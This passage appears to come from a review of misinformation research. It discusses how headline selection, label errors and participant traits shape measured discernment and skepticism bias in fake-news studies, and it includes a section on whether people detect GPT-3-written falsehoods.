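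Finally, researchers remove ambiguous items because they have to score each answer as right or wrong. Ruffo and Semeraro, for example, left out all news that they could not firmly call true or false. This excludes much misleading news, such as headlines that use an accurate statistic to imply a false cause. Participants who are good at rejecting invented stories may still be poor at noticing this kind of deception, and the usual headline task would not show it.

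### One change of headlines, two changed results

Replacing headlines affects both discernment and skepticism bias. If T is the share of true headlines that people accept and F is the share of false headlines they accept, discernment is T − F and skepticism bias is 1 − T − F. More plausible false headlines raise F, which lowers both measures by the same amount. Less plausible true headlines lower T, which reduces discernment but increases skepticism bias.

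Suppose that a group accepts 68% of ordinary true headlines and 50% of odd ones, and that it accepts 15% of absurd false headlines and 50% of plausible ones. The researcher's selection then produces these results, in percentage points:

| Headlines in the test | Discernment | Skepticism bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary true, absurd false | 53 | +17 |
| Ordinary true, half absurd and half plausible false | 36 | −1 |
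| Ordinary true, plausible false | 18 | −18 |
| Odd true, absurd false | 35 | +35 |

The people are identical in every row, but they resemble the average participant in Sultan and colleagues' American data in the second row and a more extreme version of the wary Italian volunteers in the last.

The arithmetic also helps interpret the three papers with less selective sampling, which found lower discernment and a credulity bias. More plausible false headlines produce both effects. If the main difficulty had been less plausible true headlines, discernment would still have fallen, but the bias would have shifted towards skepticism.

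### Three papers that gave up control of the selection

The three papers supply 53 of the pooled estimates, based on 10,170 participants. According to Pfänder and Altay, the headlines were collected automatically from news outlets in real time, and participants and checkers judged each one shortly after publication.

*Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, by Aslett and colleagues, explains why they collected stories automatically and tested them while they were current. People encounter a false story amid other news, and its effect on them may depend on what else they are hearing at the time. A researcher who tests the story a year later measures something different. Automatic collection also keeps researchers' biases out of the selection.

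Garrett and Bond (2021), in *Conservatives' susceptibility to political misperceptions*, used social media engagement data to find the political stories attracting the most attention. They surveyed a panel of Americans 12 times over six months, each time asking about 20 statements based on recent stories. Garrett and Bond determined which statements were true without using professional fact-checkers. This let them cover current news quickly, but the score depends on the judgment of one research team.

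In their material, the most widely shared falsehoods also tended to favour conservative positions, while the most widely shared truths tended to favour liberal ones. Choosing equal numbers of headlines favouring each side removes this pattern, but it lets researchers compare how partisans treat the same mix of material. Using the most popular stories instead measures how well partisans judge the news actually circulating. The two designs can give different results for the same people.

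### The articles that Facebook flagged

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, studied whether groups of ordinary people could help platforms find false news. They needed articles that a platform would have to classify, so they obtained 796 links from Facebook. Facebook's systems had selected these automatically, giving priority to posts that were about civic or health topics, were spreading widely, or looked likely to be false or misleading, based partly on users' comments expressing disbelief.

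The researchers excluded 299 articles with no factual claim in the headline or lede and 34 whose links no longer worked, then drew 207 at random from the remaining 463. Pfänder and Altay's description is wrong for this paper, since the articles came from Facebook and were not fresh. The fact-checkers began work in late October 2019 and the lay participants saw the articles in February 2020, when the news was at least three months old.

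Three professional fact-checkers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, independently researched all 207 articles. They rated each one on several scales related to accuracy and classified it as true, misleading, false or impossible to tell. In a trial round of 20 articles, the researchers gave them feedback and had them discuss their substantial disagreements, which turned out to be reasoned rather than careless. The fact-checkers did not communicate with one another about the rest.

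The three fact-checkers often disagreed. All three chose the same category for 49% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42%, and all three differed on 9%. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' accuracy ratings was 0.62, and 0.56 for political articles. Allen and colleagues cite similar figures for established organisations, including a correlation of 0.66 between FactCheck.org and PolitiFact. Four experienced journalists who later rated the same articles agreed with one another about as well, at 0.67, and their average rating correlated at 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average. Averaging several experts' ratings therefore gives fairly stable results, but one expert's ratings are an unreliable standard of accuracy.

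The lay raters were 1,128 Americans from MTurk, who each judged 20 of the articles by headline and lede. Half of the raters also saw the name of the website. Allen and colleagues averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and compared these averages with the fact-checkers' average.

With the source shown, groups of eight reached a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers, and groups of 22 reached 0.66. The latter is higher than the 0.62 between individual fact-checkers, but the comparison favours the crowd. An average of three experts contains less random error than one expert's ratings, so it is easier to correlate with. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the others at 0.62, the expected correlation with their average would be:

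0.62 / √[(1 + 2 × 0.62)/3] ≈ 0.72

By that standard, 22 people reading a headline and lede come close to a professional who researches the whole article, without quite matching one.

Allen and colleagues also tested whether the crowd could pick out the articles that most fact-checkers had called true. The AUC for groups of 26 was 0.86 with the source shown and 0.83 without it. Allen and colleagues stress that, despite these results, the individuals often weren't good judges. Averaging removes the errors that differ from person to person and leaves what people have in common, including any mistakes they share.

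### How much easier are the clear cases?

The effect of dropping ambiguous items can be estimated by comparing the articles on which the fact-checkers agreed with those on which they didn't. The crowd's AUC was 0.90 to 0.92 for the 102 articles on which all three agreed, and 0.74 to 0.78 for the other 105. If the ratings of true and untrue articles follow bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.9 and 1.0, so by this measure the crowd separated the two almost twice as well when the fact-checkers were unanimous.

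Allen and colleagues also applied their method to a published set of headlines that researchers had picked by hand. The crowd did substantially better on these than on the Facebook articles. This is good evidence that ordinary headline tasks are easier than the sorting that platforms face, though it comes from one research group using one method.

The true articles account for part of the difference. A typical headline task contrasts debunked stories with ordinary mainstream news, but here Facebook's systems had flagged many of the articles as suspicious, including many of the true ones. Neither flagged nor debunked articles are a random sample of what people read. Allen and colleagues could not inspect Facebook's selection process, and they acknowledge that the company might have supplied unusually easy articles to make its crowd-based programme look good.

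Uncertain labels can also shrink the measured gap without any change in people's ability. Suppose participants accept 36 percentage points more true headlines than false ones, but the researchers have mislabelled one headline in ten of each kind. The measured gap falls to 29 points, because some "false" headlines are true and some "true" ones are false. Such errors are probably more common in news that fact-checkers judge within hours of publication than in stories they debunked long ago. Lower discernment in the three papers may therefore reflect harder headlines, less reliable labels, or both.

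The result also depends on how researchers treat misleading articles. Allen and colleagues' AUC analysis compares true articles with all others, so an article that most fact-checkers called misleading counts as untrue. A reader who accepts its literally accurate headline is therefore counted as making an error of credulity. In a standard task, researchers would have excluded the article.

### Headlines are a sample too

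Researchers who recruit 1,000 participants and show them 20 headlines have a large sample of people and a very small sample of news. If the question is how well people judge news in general, the number of headlines limits the answer. A rough formula for the standard error of the gap is:

SE² = h² × (1/T + 1/F) + p²/n

Here T and F are the numbers of true and false headlines, and n is the number of participants. The spread among headlines of the same kind is h, and the spread among people's discernment scores is p.

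If h is 0.15 and p is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a study with 10 true headlines, 10 false ones and 1,000 participants has a standard error of 0.068, so the 95% interval extends 0.13 on either side of the measured gap. Recruiting 10,000 participants lowers the standard error only to 0.067. Keeping 1,000 participants but drawing each person's 20 headlines from a pool of 100 lowers it to 0.031, without taking more of their time. In Pfänder and Altay's collection, 71 of the 195 samples drew headlines from a larger pool, which had 57 items on average.

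Chance differences in which headlines each study draws could explain part of the unexplained variation between studies. Dividing 0.068 by 0.21, the typical standard deviation in the collection, gives 0.32 in units of Cohen's d. If every study drew its own 20 headlines, these chance differences alone would produce nearly a fifth of the variance implied by a spread of 0.75 between studies. That is more than country, answer scale, topic, display and source seem to explain together, though the calculation depends on the assumed value of h.

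The samples must also share some headlines, because the collection has 2,167 different items for 195 samples, or about 11 per sample, yet the median participant judged 18. If a widely used set is unusually easy, repeating it in more studies makes the average look more precise without correcting the error the set introduces.

Sultan and colleagues account for the small sample of news by including random effects for individual headlines, which treat the headlines, like the participants, as draws from a larger population. This widens the intervals and makes them apply to new headlines of the same kind. Pfänder and Altay used each study's average ratings, which omit the differences between headlines. No model can extend the result to kinds of news that the researchers didn't include.

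The effect of a treatment can vary between headlines too. Ruffo and Semeraro showed some of their volunteers the source of each story. Overall scores hardly changed, but answers to particular items changed a great deal. One true story, about an attack on a police officer in a Roma camp, resembled those that racist websites spread. Many more people believed it when they saw that it came from *Il Messaggero*, a major newspaper. Three other true stories had a clickbait style and came from blogs and imitation newspapers, and seeing the source probably misled readers. With a different mix of stories, the same experiment could have shown that naming the source raises scores or that it lowers them.

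Very short tests are especially sensitive to the choice of headlines. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* gave 306 participants a six-item news test and 12 questions about their knowledge of online security. Answers to a few of the knowledge questions were related to judgments of particular items, with no consistent pattern. Three or four of the 72 possible pairs of question and item would be expected to be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level by chance. The study found no general link between security knowledge and news judgment, but a six-item test could easily miss a modest one.

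### A standard test of discernment

If all researchers used the same headlines, their results would at least be comparable. The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST), whose false headlines are machine-written, is an attempt to provide such a set. Maertens and colleagues, who developed it, chose the headlines from a larger pool based on the answers of 409 people.

The researchers combined several statistical methods to choose the headlines. Factor analysis identifies headlines that people tend to get right or wrong together, which suggests that they measure the same ability. Item response theory estimates how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with that ability. If good and poor judges do equally well on a headline, it can't help distinguish them, so the researchers remove it. They produced a 20-headline test and shorter versions with 16 and 8 headlines.

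Maertens and colleagues then checked the test on 7,674 people in five samples, matched to the American or British population. They report that the items still related to one another as intended and that scores predicted performance on other measures. This supports using the test to compare people or to find out whether a lesson has improved their judgment.

The shorter versions are less precise. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between people. Under a standard formula for test length, cutting a 20-item test with a reliability of 0.75 to eight items of similar quality would lower its reliability to about 0.55. The shortest version is therefore better suited to comparing large groups than to assessing one person.

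The way the MIST's items were selected helps explain the very large gaps in Roozenbeek and colleagues' comparison of answer scales. The MIST is also a poor guide to the size of the gap in everyday life, because its items were not sampled to represent the news.

An advantage of machine-written false headlines is that participants can't have seen them, or corrections of them, before. But all the false headlines come from a language model and all the true ones from journalists, so participants might tell them apart partly by style. To distinguish recognizing style from judging truth, researchers would have to include true headlines written by the same model.

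### Are falsehoods written by AI harder to spot?

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) used that fuller design in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*. They showed 697 people accurate and false tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. Both kinds included some tweets written by real Twitter users and some by GPT-3, an early large language model. Participants judged whether each tweet was true and whether a person or an AI had written it.

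| Tweets written by | True tweets recognised as true | False tweets recognised as false | Gap in "true" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 72% | 92% | 64 points |
| GPT-3 | 84% | 89% | 73 points |

People recognized slightly fewer false tweets when GPT-3 wrote them than when humans did, which is the result that usually attracts attention. But they accepted many more of GPT-3's true tweets, so their discernment was higher for its text overall. GPT-3 seems to have written clearly and persuasively whether the content was true or false. A study with only false tweets would have shown the harm but not the larger benefit.

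Participants were fairly good at recognising false claims, but they did no better than chance at telling which tweets the AI had written. These are different skills, and confusing them can lead readers to doubt accurate text. Altay and Gilardi (2023) found that people are skeptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines are true or a human wrote them.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are several generations old, and current models write far more convincingly, so these experiments can't establish how well people would spot falsehoods written by today's models. With newer models too, a researcher who keeps the most persuasive of 50 generated stories sets a much harder test than one who uses the first. A fair comparison would select the human-written falsehoods in the same way.

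### Why one study found 74% and another 53%

The Italian volunteers judged 74% of their items correctly. In *Human Brains Can't Detect Fake News*, Arisoy, Mandal and Saxena (2022) report 53% accuracy, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. They recorded the brain activity of participants reading 40 articles and found no significant difference between real and fake news in brain signals or answers.

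The two experiments differ in most respects. Ruffo and Semeraro had 7,298 volunteers, while Arisoy and colleagues had 19, after dropping four whose recordings were too noisy. Volunteers in the Italian study mostly saw a headline and a short excerpt on their own screens. Those in the other study wore a headset and had 30 seconds to read the plain text of each article, without pictures or web addresses.

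Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Nineteen people each judged 40 articles, for a total of 760 answers. Even if the articles differed greatly in difficulty, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so the true figure would probably lie between 46% and 60%, well below both the Italian result and the 68% in Sultan and colleagues' data.

Reading full articles does not explain it either. Ruffo and Semeraro randomly assigned some volunteers to see the complete text. They averaged 14.51 out of 20, compared with 14.79 for those who saw only the headline and excerpt. The full-text group was also more likely to quit before the end, and in the second half of the test they answered faster than people with much less to read, apparently because most had stopped reading the articles.

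Ruffo and Semeraro neither encouraged nor forbade the Italian participants to look things up. About 18% opened another browser tab at least once, and they answered 78% of the items correctly, compared with 74% for the rest. Even if searching explained that whole difference, it would have raised the overall score by less than one percentage point.

The articles themselves are a more likely cause. At least one fact-checking site had rejected each of the Italian false stories, and Ruffo and Semeraro had confirmed the true ones. Arisoy and colleagues instead labelled articles by the website that published them, without checking the individual stories. They labelled an article "real" if it came from one of 45 popular mainstream sites and "fake" if it came from a list of 54 alternative sites, 24 of which had already disappeared. They selected the articles at random, subject to length. Sites with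 a bad reputation also publish accurate reports, so some participants who called a "fake" article real may have been right.

Mislabelling would have to be extreme to explain the whole result. Arisoy and colleagues' participants accepted 54% of the real articles and 48% of the fake ones, a gap of six points. If they were as discerning as the Americans in Sultan and colleagues' data, mislabelling could shrink the gap that far only if more than 80% of the articles from the alternative sites were accurate. But randomly drawn articles also include many routine reports, and a reader who sees only plain text may have no way of knowing whether an unremarkable event took place.

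The title of Arisoy and colleagues' paper is therefore much too broad. Their participants failed to distinguish articles from one list of websites from articles from another, which doesn't show that they failed to recognise false claims. The Italian score is no better as a general estimate, because it comes from 20 carefully chosen stories and from volunteers who knew they were taking a fake news test. To find out how much of the 21-point difference comes from the stories and how much from the people, researchers would need to check every article individually, then give both sets to the same participants under the same conditions.

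## Who discerns better, and who is only readier to answer "true"?

Even when everyone judges the same headlines, some people do better than others. In Sultan and colleagues' American data, analytical thinkers, older people and Democrats were better at telling true headlines from false ones. People also answered "true" more often when a headline was familiar or suited their party, whether or not the headline was true.

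### How to read the estimates

Sultan and colleagues used a single regression to estimate the effect of almost every factor on both discrimination ability (d′) and response bias. A positive effect on response bias means more "true" answers, or a lower c.

Age, education, analytical thinking and congruence were each divided by two standard deviations to make the factors comparable. The effect of age is therefore the difference between people about 31 years apart, while the effect of party or gender is the difference between the two groups. These effects are comparable because moving from one group to the other is also a change of two standard deviations when the groups are equally large.

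The last two columns of the table convert the estimates into percentages, for people who are average in every other respect.

| Comparison | Change in d′ | Change in response bias | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 26 → 57 | +0.38 | −0.19 | 71% → 71% | 33% → 21% |
| Low → high analytical thinking | +0.66 | −0.19 | 69% → 74% | 36% → 19% |
| Democrats → Republicans | −0.42 | +0.12 | 73% → 70% | 22% → 33% |
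| Low → high education | +0.07 | +0.10 | 69% → 74% | 26% → 28% |
| Men → women | +0.01 | −0.07 | 73% → 70% | 28% → 25% |
| Low → high political congruence | +0.10 | +0.29 | 65% → 77% | 23% → 31% |

The effects of education, gender and congruence on d′ are not credible, meaning that their 95% credible intervals include zero. Education is borderline, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.13.

The percentages show that older people do better only on false headlines. Their better discrimination would lead them to accept more true headlines, but they are also more reluctant to answer "true", and the two effects cancel out. An experiment with only true headlines would therefore find no age difference, and one with only false headlines would exaggerate how much better older people discern.

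Analytical thinking was missing for 31% of the data, education for 11% and party for 7%, mostly because some studies had not measured them. Sultan and colleagues filled each gap with the average, which adds no information about the missing factor and weakens the adjustment of the other factors' effects. In the eight studies without a measure of analytical thinking, for example, an apparent effect of age could partly be an effect of analytical thinking.

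### Analytical thinking, education and gender

Researchers usually measure analytical thinking with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

People who score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) accept far fewer false headlines and slightly more true ones. The usual explanation is that they stop to think instead of trusting their first impression, but Sultan and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the CRT measures. High scorers may put in more effort, or they may know better which clues to look for. Carelessness could also contribute to the correlation, since it lowers scores on both the CRT and the headline task.

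In an experiment in Chile, Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026) tried to interfere with reflection directly. For *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, they had 634 people, nearly all university students, judge 32 headlines about COVID-19. For half of the headlines, participants kept a five-digit number in mind while they decided. This slowed them down and they often forgot digits, but their d′ hardly changed (2.76 with the extra load, 2.78 without). Judging the headlines was probably too easy for a fair test, because participants accepted only about 9% of the false ones even under load.

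In Sultan and colleagues' data, education has only a small effect on discernment and mainly goes with a greater readiness to answer "true". But their estimate compares people with the same CRT score. If education improves judgment by making people more analytical, or if analytical people stay in education longer, this comparison removes part of the difference between more and less educated people. Studies that don't adjust for analytical thinking find a clearer relation. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* (Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.25 between education and d′ among 500 Americans. In Schemer and colleagues' survey of 19 countries, better-educated people were also slightly better at discernment.

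The results for gender conflict. Sultan and colleagues found no difference in discrimination, though women were slightly more cautious. Dobbs and colleagues found that men discriminated better, with a d′ 0.38 standard deviations higher than women's, and that response bias did not differ. Since Sultan and colleagues' estimate combines many sets of headlines and Dobbs and colleagues used only one, the male advantage may be specific to that set.

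### Familiar headlines seem truer

Only six of the 31 experiments asked participants whether they had seen a headline before, so Sultan and colleagues analysed familiarity separately, with 2,619 people. Familiarity had an effect of +1.03 (0.67 to 1.34) on response bias, by far the largest in their study. Its effect on d′ was +0.16, which was not credible.

If familiar and unfamiliar headlines lay equally far on either side of the average in the main analysis, people would accept 87% of familiar true headlines and 50% of unfamiliar true ones. They would also accept 44% of familiar false headlines and 14% of unfamiliar false ones.

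The usual explanation is the illusory truth effect. People process a statement more easily when they have seen it before, and they take this ease as a sign that it is true. This misleads them when a false story keeps reappearing in their feeds.

Self-reported familiarity can't prove that repetition caused the belief. A plausible headline may feel familiar to someone who has never seen it, or a person may remember a true story because several reliable outlets covered it. Sultan and colleagues excluded experiments in which researchers controlled what participants had seen beforehand. However, they note that such experiments have repeatedly found that exposure increases belief, even months later for trivia statements.

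Repetition also affects some people more than others. Lyons (2023), in *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation*, reanalysed three representative American surveys in which 8,730 people rated headlines in two rounds. The effect of earlier exposure on perceived accuracy increased with age and was strongest among people over 60, especially for false news.

### News that suits one's politics

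A headline that favours Republicans is politically congruent for a Republican and incongruent for a Democrat. In the 31 samples where Pfänder and Altay could compare the two kinds of news, discernment was almost the same, at 0.08 standard deviations higher for incongruent news (−0.01 to 0.17). But skepticism bias rose from −0.20 for congruent news to 0.58 for incongruent news, a shift of 0.78.

Sultan and colleagues also found that congruence had a clear effect on response bias (+0.29), but they could not distinguish its effect on d′ from zero. Their small estimate for d′ (+0.10) is in the opposite direction, towards better discernment of congruent news, which is another reason to think congruence makes little difference to discernment on average. They found no credible difference between the two parties in the effect of congruence.

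The sizes are similar too. The typical standard deviation in Pfänder and Altay's collection is 0.21, so a shift of 0.78 standard deviations is about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings of true and false news would then each fall by about 0.08 when the news is incongruent. In the table above, acceptance falls by 12 percentage points for true headlines and 8 for false ones.

Pfänder and Altay conclude that people are too skeptical of news they disagree with but not gullible about news they agree with. The second claim is weaker, because the 95% confidence interval for news people agree with runs from −0.42 to 0.01, which barely includes zero and is compatible with considerable credulity. The estimates are −0.20 for news people agree with and 0.58 for news they disagree with. The midpoint is 0.19, so politics may shift ratings equally far in both directions from a slightly skeptical starting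 point.

The choice of headlines affects the size of the shift. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* used 16 headlines that Democrats and Republicans had rated very differently in a pretest. Such headlines are useful for studying partisan bias, but they will show more of it than ordinary political news does.

Sultan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate every headline on a seven-point scale from strongly Republican to strongly Democratic, because 16 of their 31 studies had no record of which party each headline favoured. GPT-4's ratings agreed with the existing labels for 88% of the headlines that had them. Errors in rating the other headlines would tend to make the effect of congruence look smaller than it is.

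### Loyalty or expectation?

Psychologists disagree about why people more readily accept news that fits their politics. According to the motivated-reasoning account, people want to protect their beliefs and think well of their party, so they look for reasons to accept good news about it and reject bad news. According to the prior-belief account, they judge each headline by what they already believe. Someone who has read many reports of corruption in one party will find another plausible, even without wanting it to be true.

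The prior-belief account needs only small differences in expectation to explain the average effect. In signal detection theory, a person who believes that a share p of the headlines are true gets the most answers right, by their own lights, with this threshold:

c = −ln[p/(1 − p)] / d′

With a d′ of 1.19, someone who expects 54% of congruent headlines and 46% of incongruent ones to be true should shift their threshold by about 0.27, close to the 0.29 that Sultan and colleagues observed. A partisan shift of this size is therefore poor evidence of a motive, though the calculation doesn't prove that people reason this way.

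The two accounts are also hard to separate because motives can shape expectations. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* (Perez Santangelo and Solovey, 2023) gives the example of people who choose news outlets that share their politics. What they learn there may bias their judgment of later news, even if they judge it as fairly as they can. Sultan and colleagues also suggest that people see more congruent news, so familiarity could explain some or all of the effect of congruence.

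### Are analytical people more partisan?

If people use their reasoning to defend their side, those who reason best should be the most biased. Sultan and colleagues call this motivated reflection and found some evidence for it. Political congruence shifted response bias by about 0.21 for people one standard deviation below average in analytical thinking and by about 0.37 for those one standard deviation above, a difference of 0.16 (0.09 to 0.24). Analytical people still discern better overall, and their advantage in d′ is about the same for congruent and incongruent news.

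This result is hard to explain if everyone has the same political expectations. By the formula above, better judges should shift their threshold less, because they have better evidence about each headline. The prior-belief account can still explain the observed numbers without motivated reasoning if analytical people hold stronger expectations, for instance because they follow politics more closely. They would have to expect about 57% of congruent headlines and 43% of incongruent ones to be true, compared with 52% and 48% for less analytical people.

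Other studies have not found the effect reliably. Perez Santangelo and Solovey tested it in Argentina, and the journal accepted their plan before they collected the data. They asked 1,353 people to judge politicians' statements that fact-checkers had already rated, so participants couldn't rely on the name of a news outlet. Political congruence strongly increased belief, by 0.663 (0.640 to 0.685) on their model's scale. The extra partisan bias among people with higher CRT scores was only 0.016, and its interval included zero (−0.006 to 0.037).

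Sultan and colleagues advise caution about their result because the effect is modest and studies with large, representative samples have failed to replicate it. They suspect that researchers disagree partly because they use similar names for different measures, such as numeracy, education or intelligence. The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion, that analytical thinking does not protect people from partisan bias.

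### Are Democrats better judges, or do they get easier headlines?

The choice of headlines alone can create a difference between Republicans and Democrats. Dobbs and colleagues used 70 true and 70 false headlines, all about news from the previous year. Of the false headlines, 54 favoured Republicans and 16 Democrats. Of the true ones, 31 favoured Republicans and 39 Democrats.

Suppose that Democrats and Republicans are equally good judges, and that both accept congruent headlines 10 percentage points more often than incongruent ones. In this set, 56% of the true headlines but only 23% of the false ones suit Democrats, so partisan bias widens the gap between their acceptance of true and false headlines by 3.3 points. The same bias narrows Republicans' gap by 3.3 points. Democrats would therefore appear better by 6.6 points, even though the two groups are equally skilled.

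Dobbs and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with 64 headlines, 16 for each combination of truth and party. Democrats still discerned better. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.6 on the d′ scale with all 140 headlines and about 0.4 with the balanced set. The difference shrank by roughly a third, though some of this may be because a shorter test can't register very high values of d′. The remaining difference is close to Sultan and colleagues' estimate of 0.42.

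Balancing the numbers does not make the headlines equally difficult. In the balanced set, Democrats and Republicans both leaned towards "false" on pro-Democratic headlines, perhaps because these sounded less plausible. On pro-Republican headlines, Republicans leaned towards "true" and Democrats barely leaned either way. Democrats also had their largest advantage on pro-Republican headlines, the opposite of what one would expect if they did well merely by accepting stories that suited them.

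Strong Democrats had a higher d′ than weak Democrats, while strong Republicans had a lower d′ than weak Republicans, so partisanship in general doesn't explain the result. Dobbs and colleagues suggest that strong partisans of both parties follow more news, but that Democrats use a wider range of sources. If so, the difference would come from what people have learned about politics, and it could change if their sources changed.

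Outside the experiment, the mix of headlines is not balanced. The most widely shared falsehoods in Garrett and Bond's surveys tended to favour conservatives, so Republicans may face a harder task even if the parties are equally partisan. The gap found in studies with unbalanced headlines probably comes from both the remaining difference in skill and the uneven supply of false stories.

Republicans were not unusually confident in their wrong answers. Dobbs and colleagues had participants rate how sure they were of each answer, then measured how well these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, given the person's d′. A score of 1 is ideal, and the average was 0.86. The parties did not differ significantly with the full set of headlines, and Republicans did slightly better with the balanced set. Earlier research had found that three in four people overrate their ability to recognise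 made-up news, and that the worst judges overrate it most, but those studies asked people to compare themselves with other Americans. People can know which of their own answers are doubtful without knowing how well others would do.

### Fifteen traits in two studies

Personality and thinking style may predict belief in false news better than age or party does. Hubeny and colleagues measured 15 traits in two studies, each with 80 items. In the first, 274 Americans judged political headlines, and in the second, 222 people, mostly British, judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines. In each study, half the items favored one side of the issue and half favored the other.

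Each participant received three scores: truth sensitivity (d′), acceptance threshold (c) and myside bias. Myside bias is the threshold for incongruent items minus the threshold for congruent ones, so a high score means a person demands less evidence for claims they like. Myside bias averaged 0.66 for politics and 0.90 for vaccines.

All three scores helped predict which people would believe false items. Hubeny and colleagues calculated the scores from half of the items and used them to predict belief in the false items of the other half, so that no answer was used to predict itself. In the political study, the acceptance threshold predicted this belief better than truth sensitivity did. General caution therefore matters a good deal for belief in false news, even though it is not a skill.

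Four traits predicted truth sensitivity in both studies. Sensitivity tended to be higher in people who scored higher on cognitive reflection and on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. It tended to be lower in people who scored higher on conspiracy mentality, a general belief in secret plots, and on bullshit receptivity, a tendency to find profundity in meaningless sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." The table gives the correlations, with politics first and vaccines second.

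| Trait | Truth sensitivity | Acceptance threshold | Myside bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.02, −0.01 | 0.11, −0.12 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.15, 0.08 | 0.13, −0.12 |
| Bullshit receptivity | −0.25, −0.22 | −0.14, −0.07 | −0.25, −0.02 |
| Conspiracy mentality | −0.14, −0.48 | −0.23, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.26 |

A further analysis suggests that these four traits predict sensitivity mainly through what they have in common, which Hubeny and colleagues call reflective open-mindedness. Narcissism was also associated with lower sensitivity in both studies, but in the vaccine study the association was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to the vaccines. The Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) did not predict sensitivity in either study.

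No trait reliably predicted the acceptance threshold. Six traits were related to it in the political study, but none were in the vaccine study. Analytical people were no more cautious than others in either study, though Sultan and colleagues found them more cautious. They were slightly more skeptical in Argentina, and there was no relation in Chile. Whether analytical people lean towards "false" seems to depend on the material. Most studies find that they discern better, but in Argentina the relation between analytical thinking and discernment was too weak to distinguish from zero.

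The results for myside bias are a problem for both explanations of partisan bias. The motivated explanation, that people distort their judgments to protect their self-image, predicts more bias among those with low self-esteem or high neuroticism. If people merely apply strong prior beliefs, those with more intellectual humility should be less biased. None of these predictions held in both studies. People with a strong need to belong showed slightly less myside bias in both, although the motivated explanation predicted more. That relation was no longer significant after adjustment for party or vaccine attitudes. After the same adjustments, bullshit receptivity was the only trait significantly related to myside bias in both studies, and more receptive people showed less bias.

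With samples of this size, Hubeny and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of at least about 0.17 to 0.19. They may have missed weaker ones, so the accounts could be right about the cause of myside bias even though broad personality tests don't reveal it.

### Do the same traits matter outside the United States?

The Chilean students studied by Puebla and colleagues showed much the same pattern as Hubeny and colleagues' participants. Discernment correlated positively with CRT scores (0.18) and negatively with belief in pseudoscience (−0.37), belief in conspiracy theories (−0.30) and bullshit receptivity (−0.21). These traits correlated more weakly with the criterion c, and Puebla and colleagues conclude that traits affect belief in false news mainly through discrimination.

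That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the researchers measured the criterion, c, less precisely than d′. When they calculated each score separately from odd-numbered and even-numbered headlines, the two halves correlated at 0.40 for d′ but only 0.21 for c. Noise in a measure weakens its correlations with other measures. A standard correction for this changes bullshit receptivity's correlation with d′ from −0.21 to −0.27, and its correlation with c from −0.19 to −0.33. After the correction, bullshit receptivity is more closely related to c than to d′, while pseudoscience is still more closely related to d′.

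News habits were only weakly related to discernment in Schemer and colleagues' 2022 survey of 19,037 people in 17 European countries, the United States and Brazil. Respondents rated ten statements about Russia's war against Ukraine, and their sensitivity, measured with the AUC, averaged 0.615. Very frequent newspaper use was associated with an AUC 0.016 higher than no newspaper use, and getting news through messaging services such as WhatsApp with one 0.016 lower. Television and social media made no difference.

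Political interest had a larger effect (+0.033), and agreement with pro-Russian positions had the largest (−0.042). As with the American parties, this last result may depend on which statements were chosen, since ten can't represent everything people had heard about the war. All the factors together explained only about 6% of the differences in AUC between people, but scores based on ten statements are so noisy that no set of predictors could have explained most of the variation.

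### Why do older people judge well but share more false news?

Older people's good results are puzzling because they share more false news than younger people do. In one study of Facebook, people over 65 shared false stories at more than twice the rate of the age group just below them. Many researchers have blamed poor digital skills, but people who can't recognise false news online should also do badly in a headline task.

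Older people's advantage in Sultan and colleagues' data may partly reflect who joins online panels. As Sultan and colleagues acknowledge, older people who take part in paid internet studies are probably more comfortable online than their peers. The average participant was 41, and if ages followed a bell curve, only about 7% were over 65, so the estimated effect of age depends largely on the difference between young and middle-aged adults.

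Older people's advantage is smaller or absent in other studies. Dobbs and colleagues recruited equal numbers in four age groups and found that people over 62 did better than those under 33 by 0.29 standard deviations, but the overall effect of age was not significant with the balanced headlines. Age was unrelated to sensitivity in Schemer and colleagues' survey, which set quotas for age, gender and education. But older people did discern better in Arechar and colleagues' experiment in 16 countries. Because the evidence that older people are better at judging headlines is mixed, it is safer to conclude only that they are no worse.

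The puzzle also appears within a single group of people, so selective recruitment can't explain all of it. In *Partisanship and older Americans' engagement with dubious political news*, Lyons, Montgomery and Reifler (2024) combined three representative surveys of 9,944 Americans with records of the websites they visited. Older participants visited more dubious news sites, but their discernment was indistinguishable from that of younger participants, and they rated false headlines as less accurate than younger participants did. If older participants had started with weaker skills, a lesson in spotting false news should have helped them more than it helped others, but it did not.

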